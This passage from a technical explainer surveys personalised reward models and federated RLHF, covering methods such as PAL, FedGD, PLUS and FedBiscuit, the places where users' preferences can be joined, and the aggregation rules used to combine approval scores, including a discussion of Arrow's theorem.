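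A test of PAL used summaries of Reddit posts and simulated users. Most of the users preferred the longer of two summaries, and the rest preferred the shorter. PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of choices by users in the training data and 91.6% of choices by new users, after seeing ten choices from each new user. An earlier method, P-DPO, reached about 91% for users in the training data but only 55% for new users, because it treats all new users alike.

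The result for new users is limited because the data contained only two kinds of user and a blend of two prototypes has only one free number. Ten choices are easily enough to tell whether somebody prefers long or short summaries. On a dataset of real people's choices between images, Chen and colleagues found that PAL could beat earlier models even with a single prototype. They suspect that strict instructions to raters, which are common in such data collection, had removed much of the disagreement that PAL could have used.

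### A shared starting point, tuned for each user

Fitting only a few weights for each user limits how far a personal model can differ from the shared one. Developers can instead adjust many parameters for each user if they start from a model that adapts in only a few training steps. For example, they can group similar users and train a starting model for each group, as Wu and colleagues do in their federated system.

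*Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* tested whether groups provide the best starting points. Its experiments used 40 simulated clients, split into four groups by whether they preferred elementary or PhD-level explanations and humorous or serious answers. Each client then trained for ten steps on its own choices. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after those steps, first with ten clients in every group and then with groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5.

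| Starting model | Equal groups | Unequal groups |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all data pooled on a server | 50.5 → 52.2 | 59.9 → 60.5 |
| One model per true group | 92.2 → 91.5 | 92.1 → 91.5 |
| One model, federated averaging | 50.4 → 93.5 | 61.8 → 61.8 |
| One model, federated averaging, groups sampled equally | not tested | 55.0 → 92.4 |

With equal groups, the federated model began at chance and finished above the models trained for the correct group. The researchers explain that every client has to learn to detect humour, whether or not the client likes it. Averaging the clients' models reinforces this shared skill, while the opposite preferences cancel out. The resulting model can tell the outputs apart but doesn't strongly favour either, so a few training steps are enough to fit it to either preference. When it ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the wrong output only 2.3 points higher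 on average. Pooling the data on a server instead puts conflicting labels into the same training batch, and the resulting model already favours one preference before it reaches the client.

When the groups were unequal in size, their tastes no longer cancelled out, and the larger groups dominated the average. Where the starting model was wrong, the wrong output led by 27 points, and ten steps corrected only 2% of those errors. Drawing clients equally from every group during the shared training fixed this. The groups are unknown in practice, so the proposed method, FedGD, first trains several models and groups clients by which model best predicts their choices. It then trains a single new model, sampling equally from those groups. The number of groups needn't be exact, since accuracy after ten steps was between 91.0% and 92.8% with two, three or four. Ordinary federated averaging also reached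 90.6% when trained for 400 rounds instead of 200, so unequal groups mainly slowed the shared training rather than preventing it from working.

In *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) likewise found that one shared starting model beats several clustered ones when clients can do enough tuning of their own. Kim is also the first author of the FedGD paper, so this is not independent confirmation.

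Results for real people were much less dramatic. With 34 annotators of Reddit summaries, FedGD reached 64.4% accuracy after 240 steps, compared with 63.0% for ordinary federated averaging. This gap is weak evidence that FedGD is better, because accuracy varied by about seven to nine points between annotators and the figures come from a single training run. With a larger model, Gemma-2B, personal tuning raised ordinary federated averaging from 71.3% to 71.5% and FedGD from 70.3% to 72.4%. The simulated clients had exactly opposite tastes, while real annotators probably agree on much of what makes a good summary and are less consistent.

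These clients also had plenty of data, with 1,300 pairs for each simulated client and an average of more than 4,000 for each real annotator. The study therefore helps developers choose a starting model, but it doesn't show how much ten labels would improve that model.

### Descriptions of a user

Fitting and fine-tuning both change the reward model's parameters. An alternative is to keep the parameters fixed and give the model a description of the user as an extra input. In variational preference learning (VPL), one network converts a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, and the reward model uses that list along with the prompt to score outputs. Adding a new user requires some of their past choices but no further training.

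Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL and PAL with their own method on simulated users, each with two traits such as a liking for concise answers. They used each method's reward model to produce personalised answers, and a language model judged how often these beat unpersonalised ones. The win rates, in per cent, depended on how many choices each new user had made:

| Method | 5 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
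|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77 | 83 | 85 |
| VPL | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| PAL | 56 | 59 | 61 |

VPL did as well as PReF after five choices but stopped improving after ten. PAL did far worse in this comparison than in its own developers' test, which had only two kinds of user. In another comparison, on users already in the training data, Barreto and colleagues' model scored 61.6% and VPL 61.5%. The methods' ranking evidently depends on the kind of users in the test. Developers of a rival method ran each comparison.

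Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, replaced the list of numbers with a written summary. Their method, PLUS, appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. It trains two models in alternation:

1. A summariser reads a user's past conversations and writes a short text $z$ about that person.
2. The reward model reads $z$ together with two outputs and predicts which one the user preferred.
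3. The summariser earns a higher reward the more probability this prediction gives to the real choice, $\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+ \mid z) - r(x,y^- \mid z)\big)$.
4. The reward model trains on the new summaries, and the cycle repeats.

The training matters because an untrained summariser tends to describe what a user talked about instead of what they prefer. For Ana, it might write "asked about limescale" when the reward model needs "wants two-line answers". Users can read and correct a summary, which they can't do with a list of numbers.

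PLUS improved accuracy by 11% to 77% over a single reward model for everyone, depending on the dataset. With new users and new topics, it improved on the best earlier personalised method by 25%. Some of the users were simulated, including a set in which half wanted to talk about dogs and half about cats. Others were real people from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with chatbots. When Nam, Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the summaries of PRISM users, its answers beat its default ones 72% of the time.

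### What yes-or-no labels would change

The approval threshold $t_u$ cancels out of a pairwise choice, but with yes-or-no labels the fit has to estimate it for each user along with the weights. Ben's example assumed a threshold of zero. If it were unknown, his three noes could partly reflect strictness. A penalty can pull $t_u$ towards the average user's threshold, just as it pulls the weights. Ben would still need to judge varied answers, because if he saw only long answers and rejected them all, his labels wouldn't show whether he dislikes length or rejects nearly everything.

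The shared network would need new training too. A feature that has the same value for both outputs also cancels out of a pairwise choice, so the network never learns to use it. One such feature is whether a question concerns medicine, where users may be stricter. In PAL, the threshold would become a distance, and Ben would approve of outputs within that distance of his ideal point. VPL takes pairs of chosen and rejected outputs as input, so developers would have to redesign that step. PLUS can already take conversations without preference labels as input, and a thumbs-down could be included in the text.

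PReF can ask Ben about the most informative pair, but a chatbot's user gives yes-or-no labels to whichever answers appear in ordinary use. The 40 or more random pairs are therefore a better guide to how many labels a chatbot would need than the 15 selected ones. The developers at Google described earlier clicked about once every four months. At that rate, ten labels would take more than three years and 40 would take 13. Unless users click far more often, or the operator asks them directly, most personal models would stay close to the population average.

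### Users unlike the others

These methods need less data because they assume that people's tastes vary in a limited number of ways. Critics can object that this leaves out unusual users. Suppose one user in a hundred approves only of answers that cite a source. If the shared network has no feature for citations, no set of weights can represent that preference, however many labels the user provides. Fitting will instead put weight on other features, such as brevity or friendliness.

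Developers could easily overlook such a user. On PRISM data with 40 choices per user, many of them simulated, Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six features. But they measured average performance, and a seventh feature that improved predictions by 20 percentage points for 1% of users would raise the average by only 0.2 points.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in PAL. Because the blend can't contain negative weights, PAL must place every user between the prototypes. If one prototype represents a preference for 50-word answers and another a preference for 200-word answers, PAL can represent someone who wants 100 words but not someone who wants ten. Free weights on shared features are less restrictive, since they can be negative or very large, but they are still limited to the features the network has learned.

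The results on unseen users answer part of the objection. In Barreto and colleagues' experiment, accuracy hardly fell as the simulated population became more diverse, as long as the model learned at least 32 features. Shared features can therefore represent users who combine common tastes in rare ways. But the new users' tastes came from the same 13 features as everyone else's. Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated newcomers also drew on the same traits as the training users, and PAL's belonged to the same two camps. High accuracy on these newcomers doesn't show that the methods would work for a person who cares about something absent from the training data.

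Barreto and colleagues came closer to that case by using existing reward models, trained on human choices, as stand-ins for users. They left out one stand-in at a time and then adapted to it with 50 choices. In most cases their method matched or beat the alternatives. But each stand-in averages the tastes of many people, so the most unusual tastes have probably disappeared. They also removed every example on which two or fewer stand-ins differed from the majority, which would include those where only one did.

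The FedGD experiments show a different risk to minorities. The model could represent the tastes of the simulated minority clients, but they still did worse because there were few of them. Equal sampling helped, but it requires enough similar clients to form a group. A person with a unique taste would need either many more labels and a model with more freedom to adapt, or a written description such as "wants sources cited". A description can express preferences for which the network has no existing feature, although the reward model would still have to apply it correctly.

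## Where the separate models can be joined

Suppose that Ana, Ben and a thousand other users each have a reward model. To train one shared language model, the operator has to combine them somewhere between the users' clicks and the finished text generator. There are five places to do this, and at each one the users' devices send something different to the server:

- Labels: Ana's device uploads her prompts, the outputs she saw and her yes-or-no feedback, and the server trains the reward models.
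- Reward-model parameters: her device trains a reward model and uploads its parameters, which the server averages with those of other users.
- Scores: the server sends out newly written outputs, and her device returns the number that her reward model gives each one.
- Votes: her device returns only a yes or a no for each output, or names the better of two.
- Language models: her device trains a copy of the language model on her rewards and uploads the changes for averaging.

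Companies that pool all clicks already combine their users' feedback at the labels. Pooling need not hide disagreement between users, since a server that stores a user ID with every click can still fit a reward model for each person and combine the scores later. But the server then also holds everyone's prompts, which can stay on users' devices if the combining happens at any of the other four places.

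A system may join models at more than one of these points. *APPA* first trains a single preference predictor with federated averaging, which joins the groups' models by averaging their parameters. Each group then gives this predictor a few of its own examples and sends the resulting scores to the server.

### Averaging parameters or averaging scores

For a linear model on shared features, averaging the users' parameters gives the same result as averaging their scores:

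$$\sum_u w_u\,\big(\mathbf{w}_u \cdot f(x,y)\big) = \Big(\sum_u w_u \mathbf{w}_u\Big) \cdot f(x,y)$$

The left side is the average of the users' scores, and the right side is the score from their averaged weights. Suppose Ana's weights for brevity and friendliness are 3 and 0, and another user's are −1 and 2. A short, friendly answer scores 3 under Ana's model and 1 under the other user's, for an average of 2. The averaged weights are 1 and 1, so the answer also scores 2 under them.

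Averaging the two users' weights is meaningful only if both models use the same features. If each user had trained a separate network, the first feature might measure brevity in Ana's network and friendliness in the other user's.

Averaging the models' parameters gives the same scores as averaging their scores, whatever the parameters are, only if the score is a weighted sum of the parameters plus a fixed amount, which is a linear model on shared features. Even a very small network can break this equality. Suppose a two-layer network with one parameter per layer, $a$ and $b$, gives an answer the score $r = a \cdot b \cdot x$, where $x$ is the answer's brevity. Ana's model has $a = b = 1$ and Ben's has $a = b = -1$, so both give every answer the score $x$. But the averaged parameters are $a = b = 0$, so the merged model gives every answer a score of zero.

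Federated averaging still works on large networks because the clients' copies start each round from the same parameters, $\phi_0$, and don't move far from them. For a small change $\delta_u$, the score is almost linear in the change:

$$r(\phi_0 + \delta_u) \approx r(\phi_0) + \delta_u \cdot \nabla r(\phi_0)$$

Averaging the changes then comes close to averaging the scores. The approximation gets worse as clients train for longer between rounds or as their changes point in more different directions.

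Averaging the reward models' parameters gives the operator one model to run instead of a thousand, but the merged model returns only one number per output. If that number is zero, the operator can't tell whether all users are indifferent or half of them love the output and half hate it.

### Before or after the sigmoid

An operator who joins users' scores by averaging has to decide whether to average logits or probabilities. With yes-or-no feedback, each user's reward model computes a logit, $(r_u - t_u)/s_u$, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability of approval.

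Suppose Ana's logit for answer A is +4 and Ben's is −1. The average logit is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. If each model applies the sigmoid first, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.27, with an average of 0.63. If each model only votes, there is one yes and one no. Answer B is less divisive, with a logit of +1 from both users:

| What the server averages | Answer A (+4 and −1) | Answer B (+1 and +1) |
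|---|---|---|
| Logits, then applies the sigmoid | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Probabilities | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Votes | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A language model trained on average logits would learn to write answer A, while one trained on average probabilities or votes would learn to write B.

The average probability predicts the approval share, the fraction of users who would say yes. The average logit gives more weight to strong feelings. If Ana's logit for answer A rose from 4 to 10, the average logit would rise to 4.5, or a probability of 0.99, while the average probability would stay at 0.63. One enthusiast, or one reward model that mistakenly produces extreme numbers, can therefore outweigh several mild objectors. Whether enthusiasm should count this way is a question of fairness.

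Votes discard how likely each user is to approve. If three users would approve of an answer with probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05, two of their three models vote yes, although the expected approval share is only 36%. Gans warned that a model loses this information when it rounds its probabilities too early.

### One selector or several

Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) built one system that combines the clients' model parameters and a second that also uses a vote. Both use "binary selectors", which take a prompt and two responses and output "A" or "B". "Binary" here refers to the choice between two responses, and no client marks a single response yes or no.

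The researchers chose selectors to save computation. A selector reads a pair of outputs as a single text. Training an ordinary reward model on the pair requires scoring each output separately and keeping both calculations in memory until the update, which is a heavy load for a phone.

The simpler system, FedBis, has four steps:

1. Each client collects pairs of outputs and records the preferred one. It stores every pair in both orders, so that the selector can't learn to favour whichever output comes first.
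2. The clients train copies of one selector, and federated averaging merges the copies.
3. On the server, the language model writes several outputs for each prompt in a separate collection, and the selector picks the better output of every possible pair. Four outputs make six pairs. The result is synthetic preference data, a set of choices that no client actually made.
4. The server trains the language model on these choices with DPO.

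FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors instead of one. In a warm-up phase, each selector trains for 50 rounds with randomly drawn clients, which makes the selectors slightly different. The server then sends all the selectors to every client. Each client measures how well each selector predicts choices held back from training, reports the errors, and joins the group of the selector that fits best. When a group is too large, the server moves the surplus clients to selectors that fit them less well, until group sizes differ by at most one. Each group trains its own selector, and the server repeats the grouping every 50 or 100 rounds. The selectors vote to label each pair of outputs, and there are no ties because the number of selectors is odd.

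Balancing the group sizes prevents a selector from training on only a few clients, but it limits how well the groups can match people's tastes. With 53 clients and three selectors, the groups have 18, 18 and 17 members. Ten clients with the same unusual taste would have to share a selector with at least seven others, and that selector would have one of the three votes.

Wu and colleagues first tested the systems on summaries of Reddit posts. The clients were 53 annotators who had made 92,858 choices between them, ranging from one choice to 12,985 per person. After training, the language model summarised 6,553 other posts, and an AI judge compared each summary with one written by a person. An untrained LLaMA-2-7B won 76.8% of these comparisons. After training, its win rates, in per cent, depended on the model that served as the selector:

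| Selector | One selector (FedBis) | Three selectors | Five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 89.6 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 86.2 | 91.3 | 89.9 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 91.9 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

Every version improved the language model considerably, but using several selectors worked better than using one only when the selectors were Gemma. Training a smaller language model, Gemma-2B, produced the same pattern.

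The second test, on question answering, used 200 artificial clients. Wu and colleagues took 260,814 pairs of Reddit answers, treated the answer with more likes as the preferred one, and gave each client a different mix of topics. The selectors used Gemma-2B. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's, correcting for length. LLaMA-2-7B won 4.80% of the time before training, 5.25% after training with one selector, and 5.63% with three. The error range for one selector overlaps the ranges for three selectors and for no training. With Gemma-2B as the language model, one selector did better than three, at 4.58% against 4.03%.

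The researchers attribute the pattern to how much the clients disagreed. The summary annotators had met occasionally to agree on standards, so there was little disagreement for separate selectors to preserve. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why three Gemma selectors beat one on the same annotators' choices. The question-answering test doesn't settle the matter either, because its clients differed in topic rather than taste, and each label already reflected many readers' likes.

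Less training per selector may also help explain the results. In the summarisation test, five clients trained in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 2,500 client updates. A single selector receives all of them, while three selectors receive about 830 each and five receive 500 each. Five selectors did worse than three in all three rows of the table. Wu and colleagues did not compare them with equal training per selector, so the benefit of keeping groups apart remains uncertain.

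In both systems, the server averages Ana's selector with those of other clients and keeps no separate model of her. FedBiscuit does use voting, but each vote comes from a selector shared by a group of clients.

### Sending outputs to the users' reward models

The server can keep Ana's model separate throughout by leaving it on her device and collecting its scores. *APPA* and an earlier study by the same researchers use this approach, with countries or demographic groups as the clients. In each training round, every client scores a new batch of outputs.

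The server receives a list of scores for each output, so it can identify who disagrees and apply any aggregation rule. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares the average, the lowest score, the highest score and a set of weights that changes during training. A server that only averaged parameters would have to train again to make this comparison.

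Separate scoring requires many evaluations when there are many users. If training produces 10,000 outputs and there are 1,000 users, their devices have to make ten million evaluations and stay reachable while training runs. If the reward models share features, the devices have less to do. Ana's device could send her short list of weights, $\mathbf{w}_u$, once, and the server could then compute her score for any output. But those weights describe her taste, and she may not want to share them.

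*Federated Agent Optimization* outlines another way to reduce how much data the server needs from each user. A language model on the server proposes a scoring rule, and each client checks the rule against its private records and sends back only the result. If the rule were "reward answers under 50 words", for example, Ana's device would report how well it matches her past clicks. The server would need one number from each user per rule instead of one per output. However, a rule simple enough to write down might miss much of what a trained reward model can detect.

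### Asking one client at a time

The server can score each output with one client's reward model instead of all of them. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* does this for models that answer questions about images. Each client trains its own reward model, and the clients jointly train a router, a small network that learns which client's data a question and answer resemble. While the server trains the shared model, the router picks a client for each output, and that client's score becomes the reward. The router keeps training during this stage because the outputs change as the shared model improves.

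In the main experiment, each of three clients specialised in one type of question: diagrams, printed material such as books and posters, or positions. The researchers measured the shared model's accuracy, in per cent, on these three types and on a wider set that added eight others:

| Source of the reward | Clients' own question types | All eleven types |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 76.4 | 62.4 |
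| Average of the clients' scores | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| One reward model with averaged parameters | 69.7 | 62.7 |
| A client chosen at random | 53.9 | 50.0 |
| A client chosen by the router | 80.0 | 70.1 |

On the clients' own questions, training with either kind of averaging made the model worse, while routing improved it. Routing also did better than averaging scores when the clients' reward models had three different architectures, though its lead was smaller (77.9% against 74.2%). Averaging parameters would be impossible in that case.

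These questions have correct answers, which makes routing look better than it might for a chatbot. A reward model trained only on diagrams scores posters unreliably, so including it in an average adds error. Ana and Ben, however, disagree because their tastes differ. Each model may predict its owner's preferences correctly, so if both users ask about kettles, the router has no correct choice between the models. Sending every household question to Ana's model would impose her taste on Ben. Routing makes more sense when users ask about different subjects. For example, medical answers could go to the reward models of people who ask medical questions.

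The router also depends on outputs resembling some client's data. In one test, the training questions came from a source unlike any client's, and routing did slightly worse than a method based on Srewa and colleagues' changing weights. That method queries every client about every output. It had reached only 53.3% on the clients' own questions in the main experiment.

Before sending its scores, each client standardised them by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Without this step, accuracy with routing fell from 80.0% to 62.1%, even though all the reward models had the same architecture. Raw scores from separately trained reward models evidently don't share a scale, which matters for any system that joins scores.

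With yes-or-no feedback, standardising scores by subtracting each user's average also removes the user's approval threshold. A user who dislikes nearly everything would then look the same as one who likes nearly everything, if they rank outputs in the same order. Approval probabilities avoid this because they already run from zero to one and, if the reward models are well calibrated, mean the same thing for each user.

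### Averaging the language models

The last place to combine users' preferences is the language model itself. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps both the feedback and the reward function on the client. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own reward, and the server merges the copies by federated averaging.

If clients take just one plain gradient step per round, this amounts to training on the average reward. Writing $J_u(\theta)$ for the reward that a language model with parameters $\theta$ earns from user $u$ on average, and $\eta$ for the step size, the update with $K$ equally weighted users is

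$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{1}{K}\sum_u \eta\, \nabla J_u(\theta) = \theta + \eta\, \nabla\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_u J_u(\theta)\Big)$$

When clients take more steps per round, each copy moves towards its own user's taste before the server averages the copies, so the equality holds only approximately. Clients usually take several steps anyway, because this reduces exchanges with the server.

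Fan and colleagues proved a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best shared model. Under their assumptions, the expected shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{L}{\mu T}\,\Delta_0 + \frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K} + \frac{L}{\mu}\,\lambda H_{\max}$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial shortfall, and $L$, $\mu$, $G$ and $\sigma$ describe the shape of the objective and the noise in training. Each client's reward combines a basic reward with human feedback, which has weight $\lambda$ and a maximum size of $H_{\max}$. More rounds shrink the first term and more clients shrink the second, but the third shrinks only if human feedback is given less weight. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a system like Ana's, in which the reward comes entirely from users. The proof also relies on a condition that the researchers acknowledge is strong for reinforcement learning.

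The experiments used simulated feedback. In one, the clients were ten users of the film site MovieLens, and a small network predicted whether each would rate a film highly. A program compared the predictions with the users' real ratings and returned "too high", "too low" or "about right". Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% in five rounds, but the correlation between the predicted and actual order of each user's films ranged from 0.06 to 0.61.

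The other experiment trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Each of five clients held about 10,000 reviews and combined a fluency score with a sentiment score from a separate classifier. The clients differed only in how they weighted the two scores, with sentiment counting for between 10% and 90%. In a single run, the average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds, and the federated model matched or slightly exceeded one trained centrally. Because all the clients wanted the same two things, the experiment did not test what happens when users want opposite things.

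Wu and colleagues compared their method, FedBis, with a baseline in which clients ran DPO on copies of the language model and the copies were then averaged. On the summarisation task, the baseline barely changed LLaMA-2-7B's score, from 76.8% to 77.0%, while FedBis raised it to 91.9%. Gemma-2B's score fell from 67.3% to 49.0% under the baseline. They suggest that the baseline did poorly because it trained on texts from the clients' datasets, which differ from what the language model writes, while FedBis trained on the model's own outputs. If so, at least part of the gap comes from the training texts rather than from where the clients' models were joined.

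### Merging language models after training

Federated averaging merges the copies after every round. Two studies from 2023 merged language models only once, after each had finished training on a different reward. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started several training runs from the same model, one for each reward, and then took a weighted average of the resulting parameters:

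$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The method depends on the merged model scoring, on every reward, at least the weighted average of the separate models' scores. For example, if Ana's language model scores 10 on her reward and Ben's scores 2 on the same reward, an equal merge should score at least 6 on it. Nothing guarantees this in a neural network, as the two-parameter example showed. Rame and colleagues found that it held in their experiments, and they attribute this to the shared starting model, which keeps the trained versions close together. The property fails for networks trained from scratch.

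One test of merging used LLaMA-7B to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. For comparison, other models were trained on a weighted mixture of the two reward scores, which joins the rewards before training. The two methods offered almost the same range of trade-offs between the rewards. On a measure of distance from the ideal, where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 and mixed rewards 0.340 for news articles. For Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186.

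Merging lets the operator change the weights $\lambda_i$ afterwards without more training, whereas mixing the rewards requires another run for each new set of weights. But merging needs one run per reward, so a thousand users with separate rewards would require a thousand trained language models.

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained six language models, one for each side of three pairs of opposed preferences: elementary or expert explanations, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. A user picks one side of each pair, and the system merges the three matching models on request. Six training runs cover all eight combinations of preferences, and with ten pairs, 20 runs would cover 1,024. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for training.

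The main baseline was a single language model trained on all eight combinations of preferences. Its prompt stated the user's preferences, and its reward was the average of three scores. GPT-4 favoured the merged models in 53% of decided comparisons, but human crowdworkers favoured them in only 44%, so this comparison doesn't support merging over averaging scores. The baseline used one reward model for all the preferences because this had worked better than separate ones. Jang and colleagues suspect that the separate models' scores were hard to bring to a common scale.

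Their system never combines opposing preferences, since no user asks for both concise and thorough answers. A language model shared by Ana, who wants short answers, and people who want six paragraphs would have to combine them, and would probably write answers of medium length.

*FIRM* (2025) also combines rewards within federated training, to make a language model both helpful and harmless. In one test, half the clients used a different helpfulness reward model from the rest, and both rewards rose about as much as when all clients used the same one. However, the two helpfulness models each measured general helpfulness, so the clients were not expressing opposite preferences.

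### The five places compared

None of these studies compares all five places on the same users. For Ana's case, the strongest argument is for joining the models at the scores, especially if each device returns a probability of approval. The server can then estimate the approval share of any output, measure how divided the users are, and change the aggregation rule without refitting the reward models. Averaging parameters uses fewer resources when there are many users, but it loses that information. The server also cannot measure disagreement if it queries only one client about each output.

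| Place of joining | What the server receives | Computing cost | Does disagreement stay visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Prompts, outputs and clicks | Little on devices; the server trains all reward models | Yes, if clicks carry user IDs |
| Reward-model parameters | Model updates in every round | Repeated training on devices, then one model to run | Not after averaging; between groups if each has its own model |
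| Scores | One number per user and output | Every device scores every output, or one device does if a router chooses | Yes, including its strength, if all users are asked |
| Votes | One yes or no per user and output, or one choice per pair | About the same as for scores, with less to send | Yes, but not its strength |
| Language models | Updates to the language model, or whole trained models | Highest, since every client trains a text generator | Only before merging, as differences between the models |

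## Rules for combining rewards that conflict

Once the server has every user's score for every output, it uses a formula called an aggregation rule to combine each output's scores into one. The choice of rule can decide which output the shared language model learns to write.

Suppose five users ask how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the language model can write three answers. Three of the users, including Ana and Ben, like short answers. The other two want detail. Their reward models predict these probabilities of a yes:

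| Users | A (two lines) | B (one paragraph) | C (six paragraphs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three who like short answers | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Two who want detail | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Five common rules produce three different winners:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 | C |
| Product of the five probabilities | 0.029 | 0.078 | 0.082 | C |
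| Lowest probability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | B |
| Number of users above one half | 3 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Pairwise majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

The mean of the users' approval probabilities predicts the share of users who will approve. C has the highest mean because users who want detail love it and the others would still approve of it almost half the time. The product, which economists call Nash welfare, penalises inequality more than the mean does. Halving any user's probability halves the product, so a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it as much as a drop from 0.9 to 0.45. C's product is only slightly higher than B's.

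If answers are ranked by their lowest probability of approval, only the worst-off user counts, and B wins because it is the one answer that nobody is likely to reject. B also wins if each reward model's probability is converted to a yes-or-no vote, since 0.6 then counts the same as 0.95. In pairwise contests, each user backs the answer they are more likely to approve of, and A wins because three of the five users prefer it to either rival.

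All of these results are calculated correctly. An operator who wants the most approvals should choose the mean, and one who wants to avoid serving anyone badly should choose the minimum.

### The rules hidden in pooled feedback

An operator who fits one reward model to everybody's feedback also uses an aggregation rule, often without having chosen it. With yes-or-no labels, the rule is easy to derive. Let $p_u$ be the probability that user $u$ approves of an output, and $f_u$ the number of times the user labels it. A classifier that predicts a single probability $q$ for this output has an expected loss of

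$$-\sum_u f_u\big[p_u \log q + (1-p_u)\log(1-q)\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best prediction:

$$q = \frac{\sum_u f_u\, p_u}{\sum_u f_u}$$

The classifier therefore learns the approval share, weighted by how often each user gives feedback. If all five users give feedback equally often, C scores highest, at 0.65. If the three who like short answers give feedback 12% more often than the others, A overtakes C. If they give it twice as often, A leads C by 0.725 to 0.575.

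The operator can correct this by dividing the weight of each click by the number of clicks its user has made. With enough data, the pooled classifier then learns the plain mean, if users' decisions to click don't depend on whether they liked the answer. An operator who wants only the mean may therefore not need per-user reward models. They are necessary for rules such as the minimum or the product, which depend on how the approvals are spread.

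User IDs show how much tastes vary, even when each person gives very little feedback. In the example, 62% of labels for A and 65% of labels for C are positive, but only 32% of users would approve of both, because A and C appeal to different people. If everyone had the same taste, about 40% would approve of both. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result for pairwise choices, where two choices per person are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the types of user and how common they are.

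Pooled pairwise choices follow a different rule. In an election by Borda count, a candidate gets one point for each rival placed below it on each ballot. For language models, the Borda score of an output $y$ is the chance that a random user prefers it to a randomly drawn rival $z$. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied an old result about tournaments to reward models and showed that Bradley-Terry ranks outputs by this score. At the best fit, the model must reproduce each output's overall win rate:

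$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so an output with a higher win rate gets a higher reward. This result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every output its own score.

Suppose the five users choose between pairs of answers with Bradley-Terry noise, using the logits of their approval probabilities as scores. A then beats a random rival 56% of the time, C 51% and B 42%. So the same five users would train a reward model to prefer C if they gave yes-or-no clicks, but A if they made pairwise choices. The pairwise win rates don't show that Ana and Ben would accept C almost half the time, while the detail users would seldom accept A.

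Some developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair of outputs. The fitted model then ranks outputs by how many of these majority contests they win (Copeland's rule), which also puts A first.

An answer's Borda score also depends on which other answers are candidates. If the language model wrote ten near-copies of B, C would overtake A, because C beats B slightly more often than A does. This can easily happen, since language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires a measure of how similar two answers are. Approval shares don't have this problem, because copying B doesn't change anyone's probability of approving of A or C.

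Pooling can fail even when everyone agrees. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with a fixed, limited set of features can rank one output above another that every annotator prefers. The model is fitted to all comparisons at once, so it may get the unanimous one wrong in order to fit the others better. Averaging separate reward models avoids this failure if each user's own model ranks the two outputs correctly, because the average then does too.

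### Approval voting and Arrow's theorem

In approval voting, each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Ranking outputs by approval share works the same way, except that each user judges only the few outputs they see, and the reward models predict their judgments of the rest.

This matters because of a famous limit on voting rules that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

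- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter dictates the result.

Borda count breaks the third condition, as the example with copies of B showed. Pairwise majority meets it but doesn't always produce a ranking. If one user ranks the outputs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

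A single reward can't represent such a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which each output beats the next with a probability of two thirds. Bradley-Terry would need a reward gap of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at each step, so going once around the cycle would give a gap of 2.08 between an output and itself. The paper also shows that richer features in a reward model can expose more of these cycles, because outputs that used to look identical become separate options. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

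Ordering outputs by the share of users who approve of them can't produce a cycle, because each output has a single share. The order of A and C also depends only on who approves of A and who approves of C. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings. A yes or no compares an output with the user's approval threshold, which a ranking doesn't contain.

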